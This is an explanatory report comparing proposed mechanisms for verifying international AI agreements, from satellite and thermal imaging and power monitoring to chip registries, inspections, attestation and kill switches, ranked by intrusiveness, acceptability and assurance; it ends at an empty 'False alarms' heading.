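# Ranking proposed AI verification mechanisms by intrusiveness and acceptability

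## What is being ranked, and by what measures

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Several research groups have proposed ways to apply it to advanced artificial intelligence, where states might limit the size of models that may be trained or require safety tests before release. The proposed methods range from satellite photographs, which need nobody's permission, to outside examiners who work inside an AI company. Ranking these methods requires three measures: how much each requires of the inspected party (intrusiveness), whether that party would agree to it (acceptability), and how far the verifier can rely on the result (assurance).

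### Chips, data centers and training runs

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes three main ingredients of an AI model: data (the text and other media the model learns from), algorithms (the code that turns the data into a working model) and compute (the computing capacity used to run the calculations). In a training run, thousands of chips work together, often for months, to create the model. Fine-tuning then adjusts its behavior, and inference means using the model.

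AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI requires, and they far outperform ordinary processors at it. A data center is the building that houses the chips, with their power supply and cooling. Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a facility drawing 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s. The amount of computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible working rate, the 10-megawatt facility could finish such a training run in about a month.

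Most proposals monitor compute rather than data or algorithms, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and take up almost no space. Large-scale compute is easier to find and count, and few firms supply it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

An agreement of this kind would usually set a compute threshold, above which its rules apply. The threshold can be a total for one training run (in FLOP) or the speed of a facility (in FLOP per second). Both are proxies for danger, which is what states care about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it uses a limit on training compute because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss a better-targeted rule.

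How intrusive verification is depends a good deal on the compute threshold above which it applies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activity that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, partly because a lower threshold could mean intruding on small computing clusters and even consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. The threshold would then have to be lowered, and many more chip owners would be subject to inspection.

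### Why an agreement would need checking

Suppose two rival states both worry about where an AI race might lead. Each would accept a limit on training if the other kept to it, but would rather race than hold back alone, because a rival that cheated in secret could gain a permanent lead. If neither can see what the other is doing, both keep racing and end up worse off than under the limit. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game-theory puzzle in which two players do badly because neither can count on the other.

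When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the country would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes the exchange as an example of the "assurance dilemma". China faces the same dilemma. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that Beijing has a strong reason to defect if it restrains its own developers while believing that American labs are secretly advancing.

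Quick detection can break the deadlock by making cheating less worthwhile. When states deal with each other for years, a state gains from cheating only until the other side notices and responds in kind. China and the US agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). A channel helps them talk, but it does not show either government what the other's data centers are doing. Two months later, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, that practical, mutually acceptable verification arrangements would still take research and testing.

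The verifier is the party that checks, and it may be a rival state or an international body. The host, called the "Prover" in many papers, is the party being inspected, and it may be a state or a company. In a deal between rivals, each state is both verifier and host, so a government that wants to use a mechanism on others must also be ready to accept it at home.

The main mechanisms are satellite images and other intelligence, chip registries, location checks, attestation, network taps, re-execution, site inspections (some at short notice), interviews and whistleblower programs, and embedded evaluators. Registries record who holds each AI chip and where. Location checks estimate a chip's position, usually from how fast it responds to a signal. In attestation, a chip signs a report about itself or its software. Network taps record the data passing between chips. Re-execution repeats part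 of a declared computation to see whether the result matches. Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who work inside a developer and can see its unreleased models.

### Intrusiveness

Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whose cooperation each one needs. This is a reasonable starting point, but a host can object to a method on at least four separate grounds.

One measure of intrusiveness is how much physical entry a mechanism requires. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, while some AI proposals would keep inspectors at a data center all the time.

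Another measure is the exposure of secrets, which vary in value. Baker and colleagues observe that declaring who owns which chips reveals much less than declaring what the chips are doing. The second kind of declaration covers a company's code and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a rival who stole the weights would have the company's product.

A host may also have to accept foreign hardware or code. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a host asked to install chips with new verification features could not rule out a hidden function. Finally, some proposals include a "kill switch" that can shut systems down. Baker and colleagues advise caution with mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them.

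These four can produce different rankings. In an inspection visit, inspectors check the identifiers on the chips against a declared list. This puts foreigners inside the building, but they need not learn what the chips compute, and they leave nothing behind. Under offline licensing, the chip's built-in software stops work unless it receives a fresh permit. This reduces the need for inspectors, but the host accepts outside control over the code in every chip, and somebody else can let the permits lapse. A military that fears spies might prefer licensing, while a government that fears a cutoff in a crisis would probably accept inspections. Any single score for intrusiveness therefore depends on an unstated judgment about which of the four the host minds most.

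### Acceptability

Acceptability is whether a host would agree to a mechanism. Evidence for it can be stated acceptance, which is what a party says it would allow, or revealed acceptance, which is what it has already allowed, required or refused.

A recent promise shows the difference between stated and revealed acceptance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The announcement was stated acceptance. It becomes revealed acceptance when the evaluators are at work and have seen something the company would rather they had not. Even then, it would be little evidence that the US would admit examiners chosen by China. Wagman makes this objection, arguing that evaluators inside companies solve a problem inside the lab, not the problem between strategic rivals.

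Both kinds of evidence can mislead. Promises are easy to make, and a negotiator may refuse something early to trade it for a concession later. Conduct is harder to fake, but a host that admitted one verifier for one purpose has not agreed to admit others.

Acceptability also changes over time, so a state that refuses a mechanism in 2026 may accept it later. Wasil and colleagues expect acceptability to depend on how tense relations between the states are and how worried each is about AI. Baker and colleagues add that deep and fairly quick international cooperation followed both the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

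### Assurance

Assurance covers how confident a verifier can be of finding a violation, how soon it would find one, and how many false alarms it would raise. Wasil and colleagues ask for "early and reliable" warning, meaning that the verifier should be very likely to detect a violation, and should detect it before the violator gains a meaningful lead.

Wagman argues that perfect verification is impossible, so detection has to be likely enough, and the penalty large enough, to make compliance the rational choice. The larger the penalty, the lower the chance of detection can be. If a cheater gains G when undetected and loses L when caught, cheating has a negative expected value once the chance of detection exceeds G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, that chance must exceed 50 percent. If a secret lead in AI is worth four times the loss from being caught, it must exceed 80 percent.

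The history of arms control loosely supports the idea that states insist on verification when violations would seriously threaten their security. According to Harack and colleagues, states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the verification problem, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to seriously threaten them. An agreement on AI would look more like the chemical case if governments came to see AI as decisive for their security.

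Detection speed is separate from detection probability. For example, a yearly inspection may be certain to uncover a month-long training run, but only long after the model is finished.

A remote method that requires nothing from the host can still become intrusive if it often raises false alarms. Suppose a verifier screens 2,000 large industrial buildings, two of which hide AI chips, using a method that detects 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other buildings. The verifier will probably find both, but will also flag about 100 buildings that hide nothing, and someone then has to look inside all of them. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to an ambiguous finding, from a request for clarification to focused investigations and more intrusive measures.

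### The transparency-security trade-off

Evidence that a host is complying may also expose its secrets or weaknesses. Inspectors who visit a military base to count nuclear weapons learn other things there. Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers could use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus against his regime. A host's refusal therefore does not prove that it is breaking the rules.

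The clearest example for AI is a list of every chip's location. It would help a verifier enormously, but if an army depends on those chips, an enemy could use it to choose targets. The difficulty is greater when the information is more sensitive and when more of it is unrelated to the agreement. It also depends on what the verifier's spies already know, since a mechanism that reveals nothing new does not harm the host.

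Engineers hope to reduce the trade-off with confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret data and reveals only the result. A verifier could in principle learn that a model passed a test without seeing the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that today's version would withstand every attack a state could mount. Political scientists have also built formal models of how much exposure an agreement can survive.

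### Declared and undeclared compute

Declared compute is the compute that a host has reported to the verifier. Checking it is a separate task from finding undeclared compute, which the host has not reported and may be hiding.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Three concern data centers the verifier knows about: whether the host ran the computations it reported, whether those computations obeyed the rules, and whether the same chips did any other large job. The fourth is whether any data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, have gone unreported.

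A mechanism can be strong on the first three questions and useless on the fourth. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data center, so that the host can later show that its declared work matches the record. The paper describes undeclared compute as "fully outside of the scope", and even a flawless version of the mechanism would not reveal a second site unknown to the verifier. Satellite images may reveal an unreported building, but not the program running inside it.

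A host that means to cheat will pick the route least likely to get it caught. If a verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a violation in a declared data center and a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden one, its overall chance of catching the host is about 20 percent. Baker and colleagues call that route the "weak link" of a regime, though they acknowledge that a host might instead spread small violations over several routes.

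Finding hidden compute is the harder task in principle, because a host can open a declared building to inspectors but has no simple way to prove that no other building exists. Researchers have begun to study particular hiding places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train large models on the seabed and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it.

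The limited supply of chips helps the verifier, because every chip it can account for is one fewer that could be hidden. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from the research group Epoch AI, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Most of the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, and between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. If those chips are roughly equal to H100s, 100,000 of them would be enough to fill ten 10-megawatt data centers.

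## How published studies order the mechanisms

Since 2024, six studies have classified the ways to verify an AI agreement. They group methods by the permission each needs, the task it serves, the technology it uses, or the agreement it supports. Only one grouping closely resembles a scale of intrusiveness, and parts of it don't fit. The studies also differ on whether a host gives up more by admitting an inspector or by running chips with built-in verification features.

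### Permission, purpose and technology

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose cooperation each one needs. Five are "national technical means", which a state can use without the host's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Another three require the host to admit inspectors to data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, need rules that hardware makers would follow.

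A method that needs no permission can still be invasive. Wasil and colleagues warn that financial intelligence may be disproportionately invasive and that spying can infringe on national sovereignty. Some of the five methods also need more cooperation than their label implies. A determined host could keep its employees away from the verifier, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person conversations with employees, which the host would have to allow. To monitor power use, they suggest either obtaining grid data through espionage or installing measuring devices, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten list this method as needing the electricity company's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues group aircraft with satellites, but Koopmanschap and Barten separate them because a state can refuse to let aircraft fly over it.

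*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, begins with three goals instead: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and checking that a model evaluation is genuine. To locate chips, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and setting up cameras. Alternatively, each chip could prove its location remotely. This spares the host a visit and may reveal only a general location, but a host that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the location.

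Scher and Thiergart conclude that more access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. States that wanted an agreement this year would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections than states that could wait for better hardware. Some methods need only one kind of access. For example, the parties could let 128 chips exchange data freely with one another but sharply limit the data that enters or leaves the group. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code.

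Baker and colleagues grouped mechanisms by technology into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors (such as power meters), whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. They assessed each mechanism's chance of detecting a violation quickly, its false alarms, its cost and setup time, and the risks to the host's secrets and security. They included a mechanism in a layer if it could plausibly meet the standard on all of these, and classed it as a supplement if a host could clearly get around it or it covered too little.

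The supplements include satellite images, cameras in data centers and inspections in search of hidden chips. Baker and colleagues sort methods by robustness, so one of the least intrusive and one of the most intrusive fall into the same category. Wasil and colleagues rate satellites more highly, calling national technical means a valuable starting point. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Baker and colleagues accept that evading one method can expose a host to another. For instance, a state that hides a data center underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that can build one, and an employee may reveal it.

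Harack and colleagues rate agreements rather than mechanisms. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, as well as transfers of knowledge or chips if the sending state can accept the risk of misuse. Rules on what data centers compute are not verifiable now, in their view, but would be after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, their rating for detecting and responding to computational emergencies rises from "no" to "maybe", and their rating for regulating AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited".

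These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many small data centers, that algorithms may improve quickly, that militaries and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. Even so, the ratings depend on political will, and Harack and colleagues expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable if states do not build the infrastructure.

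How much intrusion an agreement needs depends on what it forbids. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cap on how much AI computing power a state may own. The verifier would need a declaration of ownership and a way to search for undeclared clusters, but would not need to know what the declared chips compute. A rule against training a particular kind of model would require much more intrusive verification.

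The most recent classification, by Shih and colleagues, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They present these as complementary ways to check concrete claims, so the three do not form a ranking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board instead uses separate categories for software, for hardware and for whistleblower protections. It adds that developers' reports about their own systems do not remove the need for outside verification.

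### Counts across eight proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten sort mechanisms by the three tasks a verifier must carry out: keeping monitored sites within the rules, making sure new chips reach monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. This division builds on a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI.

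Koopmanschap and Barten then mapped eight documents onto these tasks. Four propose an agreement with a compute threshold, including the one by Scher and colleagues. The other four are the verification studies by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. Adding up the entries gives these counts:

| Mechanism | Proposed agreements (of 4) | Verification studies (of 4) | Total (of 8) |
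|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On-site inspectors | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Chip location registry | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Satellite surveillance | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Challenge inspections | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Tracking of chip production | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Power monitoring | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Whistleblower protections | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Reports of compute use | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| On-chip verification | 1 | 3 | 4 |
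| Off-chip verification | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Kill switches | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Re-execution of declared work | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Offline licensing | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Inspectors and registries rank highest, so analysts evidently do not avoid a mechanism because it brings foreigners on site. Three of the four proposed agreements include kill switches, but only one of the four verification studies does. Drafters want a way to stop violations, while verification researchers mostly look for ways to detect them.

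The counts are weaker evidence of consensus than they appear, because shared authors link five of the eight documents. Aaron Scher is an author of three of the five, and the other two are the studies by Wasil and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues. All four documents that include on-chip verification are among these five.

An entry also means only that a document includes at least one policy of that type. Baker and colleagues count toward the total for satellites even though they consider satellite images a supplement. Wasil and colleagues do not count toward the total for on-chip verification, although they propose chips that report unauthorized use. Classifying that proposal as on-chip verification would raise the total from four to five.

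The same mechanism would also affect far more hosts under some agreements than others, because their thresholds differ. The four proposed agreements would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, while another proposal would start licensing at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at their rated speed. Access to unreleased models, which may be the most sensitive thing a company could grant, has no row of its own in Koopmanschap and Barten's tables.

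### Chip features and visiting inspectors

Wasil and colleagues describe inspections as potentially invasive and hardware methods as potentially privacy-preserving. Scher and Thiergart likewise see an advantage in remote location checks because nobody has to enter the building. On this view, verification through the chip itself is less intrusive for the host than a visit from an inspector.

Harack and colleagues, by contrast, give reasons to think that a new verification feature inside a chip would be harder to accept than an inspector walking through a data center without instruments. The inspector would see the layout of the building, the equipment and how it is connected, which is what the visit is meant to check and is very unlikely to include highly sensitive information. With a new chip feature, the host could not rule out a hidden function. To reassure both sides, the companies that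 design and make the chips would have to open their closely guarded work to extensive scrutiny. Even then, new chips would take years to replace the old ones.

Harack and colleagues see more political promise in separate devices outside the AI chips. These devices can be simple, and factories can make them with older technology that both sides can examine. Baker and colleagues agree that separate devices avoid the worst security problems, but they expect chip features to give the fullest view of what a chip is doing.

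Part of this disagreement disappears once the inspector's job is specified. Counting chips exposes far less than reading a developer's code. Harack and colleagues call a person who judges compliance from sensitive information an "assessor", and describe a range from assessors to fully automated tests. A verifier would trust a human assessor more than an automated test, but a host would fear that the assessor might remember secrets and pass them on. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually help, because the parties could erase an AI's memory after the job, but are unsure when such systems will be reliable enough.

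Chip features differ just as much. Confidential computing requires no fundamentally new hardware, since the H100 already offers it. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that hardware methods raise concerns about national sovereignty and misuse. These concerns apply much more strongly to licensing than to location checks.

There is still a dispute about whom the chip's maker answers to. If the United States and China agreed to monitor each other's data centers with a feature in Nvidia chips, a Chinese host would find the feature intrusive because it would worry that an American company had added a hidden switch. An American host would worry less, but a Chinese verifier might not believe what the chips reported and might ask to see the design. Inspectors avoid this problem because each side can send its own people.

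Inspections alone would not be enough, however. Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections infeasible because there are millions of AI chips in the world. They would use inspectors to check a data center's hardware at the start, to recheck small parts of it after maintenance or when suspicions arise, and to make random visits. Frequent checks on what the chips compute would need some kind of device.

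An inspector seems less intrusive than a new chip feature for confirming what hardware is in a building, but an automated device that checks what the hardware computes would usually expose less than a person with access to the code.

### A merged order

The table below combines the classifications, from least to most intrusive. The order rests on a judgment that losing secrets or losing control over chips is worse than a visit to the building. A government that cared most about keeping foreigners out would order the rows differently.

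| Mechanism | What the host must permit | What the verifier sees | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Buildings, cooling equipment, construction | Finding undeclared compute |
| Power, customs and financial records | Access to records, unless the verifier obtains them another way | Electricity use, shipments, large purchases | Finding undeclared compute |
| Chip registry | Declarations of who holds each chip and where | Number, owner and location of chips | Counting declared compute |
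| Scheduled hardware inspection | Entry to declared data centers, possibly cameras | Layout, chip identifiers, connections | Confirming the registry |
| Remote location check | A signed reply from each chip, often through new hardware | Approximate location | Confirming the registry |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Private contact with employees | What employees know and reveal | All tasks |
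| Challenge inspection | Entry at short notice to a suspected site | Whether the site holds AI chips | Finding undeclared compute |
| Network taps and analog sensors | Monitoring devices inside the data center | Signs that activity differs from the declaration | Checking declared use |
| Attestation of workloads | Reliance on a chip feature, possibly disclosure of its design | Signed evidence of what the chip ran | Checking declared use |
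| Re-execution | Use of stored code, data and model weights in a secure facility | Whether a sample gives the declared result | Checking declared use |
| Developer inspections and embedded evaluators | Outsiders' access to staff, code or unreleased models | Models, logs and safety procedures | Checking models and safety rules |
| Offline licensing and kill switches | Outside control over whether chips can run | Whether a chip has permission | Preventing or stopping violations |

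The ranking at the top of the table is fairly certain. A registry could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

The order of hardware inspections and location checks is disputable. Scher and Thiergart's reasoning would put location checks first because they require no visit. Harack and colleagues' doubts about new chip features support the order shown here. A location check that could run on existing chips with no new hardware would belong above inspections.

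Whistleblower programs are also hard to place. Wasil and colleagues group them with methods that need no consent, which would put them near the top, but Baker and colleagues say important parts of an effective program, such as regular employee interviews, depend on the host's cooperation. The host also cannot be sure in advance what a whistleblower will reveal, although the parties could limit reports to a narrow list of questions.

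Attestation would move above network taps if the parties were willing to rely on existing confidential computing, but it would move down if they demanded a new feature and full disclosure of the chip's design. The ranking of re-execution depends heavily on where it takes place. In a facility that both sides help to secure, the verifier might receive only a pass or a fail, even though the host has supplied its most valuable data.

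The order of the last two rows could depend on the host. A company might find embedded evaluators harder to accept than licensing, while a military that relied on the same chips would probably fear a shutdown more.

### Expert opinion and its limits

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations, with experience in academia, industry and nonprofits. The researchers found these experts through their professional networks, by looking at who had written relevant papers, and through recommendations from earlier interviewees.

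Baker and colleagues used the interviews to check their findings, asking whether they had missed or misjudged any mechanisms. Their list of questions included how promising each category seemed overall, but it had no rating scale. Many of the comments they quote concern technical security. Several interviewees thought that chips would be safer with a separate security section, although one said that researchers had broken such modules whenever they got hold of them. Another said it was difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. A third, with experience in manufacturing, said that many people inside a company would normally know about a change to a chip's design, which would make a secret change harder.

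These answers help judge whether a mechanism would work, but not whether a government would allow it. Wasil and colleagues also held informal interviews with specialists in AI governance. No officials or experts rated particular mechanisms in either set of interviews. In a useful survey, officials in the United States and China would rate the same list of mechanisms twice, once as the verifier and once as the host. Differences between the two ratings would show which checks a government wants to impose on others but would resist at home.

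Without such evidence, analysts have to assume what hosts care about. Baker and colleagues chose their criteria partly because history and incentives suggest that those criteria will affect whether states accept a system. This is reasonable, but they did not test it on the states concerned. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for cooperation from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis and acknowledge that these may cause problems before any technical limit does.

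In a ranking, each mechanism is also assessed alone, but negotiators bargain over packages. Harack and colleagues expect states to negotiate over many things at once, including how much hardware an agreement covers, how long verification can lag behind the activity it checks, and where the equipment is located. A host might accept an intrusive check if it came with a long delay or a narrow scope, and refuse a milder one if the host got nothing in return.

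Finally, the details within a category can matter more than the category. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a verification protocol of about 500 pages. Nuclear inspection rules have sometimes let inspectors weigh an object or measure its outside without looking at it directly, or let the host cover part of it. A government that rejects "inspections" in general might accept a visit on terms like those.

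## Detecting data centers from satellites and power use

A data center needs a large power supply, and because it turns almost all of that electricity into heat, it also needs a lot of cooling equipment. Much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. A verifier can therefore begin a search for undeclared compute without asking the host for anything.

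### What gives a data center away

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group surveys large AI sites using public sources. It distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling units with fans on top, either around the building or on its roof; rows of backup generators beside it; and a nearby electrical substation. Amazon's standard building is one exception, since it has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

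Construction is even easier to see. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, compares images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In October 2024 Khazna said it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have been nearly complete until August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the floor layout, which gives a rough idea of how many rows of equipment the building will hold.

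A finished building's exterior changes little, so ordinary photographs are poor evidence of whether it is running. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using thermal images to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because a data center's chips and cooling run around the clock. Commercial thermal satellites can now resolve details of about 3.5 meters, enough to pick out individual buildings and some of their equipment.

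A data center's electricity load is high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings draw much more power by day than by night. Koopmanschap and Barten list the other users with flat loads: cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, buildings with heavy refrigeration, and factories that run around the clock.

Satellite imaging requires no permission, although Wasil and colleagues think an agreement could make it more useful by forbidding interference with the satellites. Aircraft and drones, which take sharper pictures and can view a building from the side, need access to the country's airspace. Electricity records normally have to come from a utility, which may answer to the suspected government. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for data centers.

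Where the airspace is open, outside monitoring has already caught a company breaking a rule. In April 2025, campaigners used photographs from a commissioned flight to count 35 gas turbines at Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Its permits covered 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and FAS counted 12 in a satellite image from October. However, the campaigners knew where to look, and the turbines stood in the open.

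### Tests of detection

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is a program that checks whether a satellite image shows a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt facilities was a university cluster.

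The result fits what engineers know about cooling equipment, but it is weak evidence for an exact limit. A classifier that could find half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. They do not report the classifier's false-alarm rate, which a verifier would need to know before using it on a whole country.

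Epoch AI's survey is a larger test and relies mostly on human researchers. They start from news reports, company statements, permits and existing databases, then use images to confirm and measure each site. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

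Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that the survey covered 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the survey covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The survey then included 96 data centers with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The largest, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had just over one gigawatt, about a hundred times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail.

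The 46 percent is not a detection rate, because the missing 54 percent includes many sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI chooses to look for large sites, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and has found most of its data centers in the United States. But local governments there often publish permits, and a verifier might not get that kind of help in a closed country. Epoch AI also warns that obscure sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

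FAS is more doubtful about searching without a tip. It argues that finding even very large data centers this way may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic, and it describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts doesn't necessarily contradict this, because recognizing a data center in a picture is only part of a search. The program also has to rule out nearly every other large building in the country.

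### Measuring a site from its cooling

When a verifier knows where a data center is, outside images can give a useful estimate of its size. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the fans, measures their diameter and compares them with manufacturers' specifications. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. Dividing by cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The figure in a permit document was almost identical.

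Other estimates have been between 77 and 118 percent of reference values, though Epoch AI had adjusted its model to fit those values. More cautiously, it expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Estimates can also be badly wrong when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

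This is accurate enough to expose a large violation but not a small one. If an agreement capped each site at 100 megawatts and a verifier estimated one at 120, an error factor of 1.4 would mean the real figure could be anywhere from 86 to 168, so the host might be complying. An estimate of 300 megawatts would be much harder to attribute to estimation error.

### Limits by size

Koopmanschap and Barten examine four sizes of facility. The table adds the largest training run each could complete in 30 days, using the same working rate as earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per H100.

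| H100-equivalents (power) | Cooling visible outside | Ordinary users with a similar load | Found if nobody hides it? | Training in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 100,000 (100 MW) | Very large arrays | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines | Yes | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Paper mills, chemical plants, large campuses | Mostly | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | Much less often | 10²⁴ FLOP |
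| 100 (100 kW) | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses | No distinctive sign | 10²³ FLOP |

Data centers become harder to detect below about 10 megawatts because larger cooling towers are worth building only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt facility fits in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual enough to notice. At 1 megawatt, the operator can use the same chillers as a hospital, and at 100 kilowatts, the facility fits in a 12-meter container with common air-conditioning equipment.

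Whether these limits matter depends on the agreement. The proposals described earlier would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the highest threshold, a hidden 10-megawatt site would need more than eight years to break the rule, so a verifier could tolerate missing it. Under the lowest, a 1-megawatt site could break the rule in a month, and satellites would probably not find it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an even stricter draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, with a monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. That corresponds to about 16 kilowatts, roughly 1/600 of the 10-megawatt limit, so satellites cannot enforce it.

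These figures assume that the host does not try to hide its data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if it does, nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal. They describe concealment as under-investigated, so the range is an untested judgment. Finding nothing in a country's satellite images is fairly good evidence that it has no openly built large site, but much weaker evidence that it has no secret one.

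Better chips will also change the table, because heat and electrical load depend on megawatts, while an agreement would probably set its limits in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site held about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity per megawatt would rise from about 840 to 2,290 H100-equivalents. If the projection is right, a building just small enough to escape notice could hold nearly three times as much compute in 2028 as in 2026.

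### False alarms

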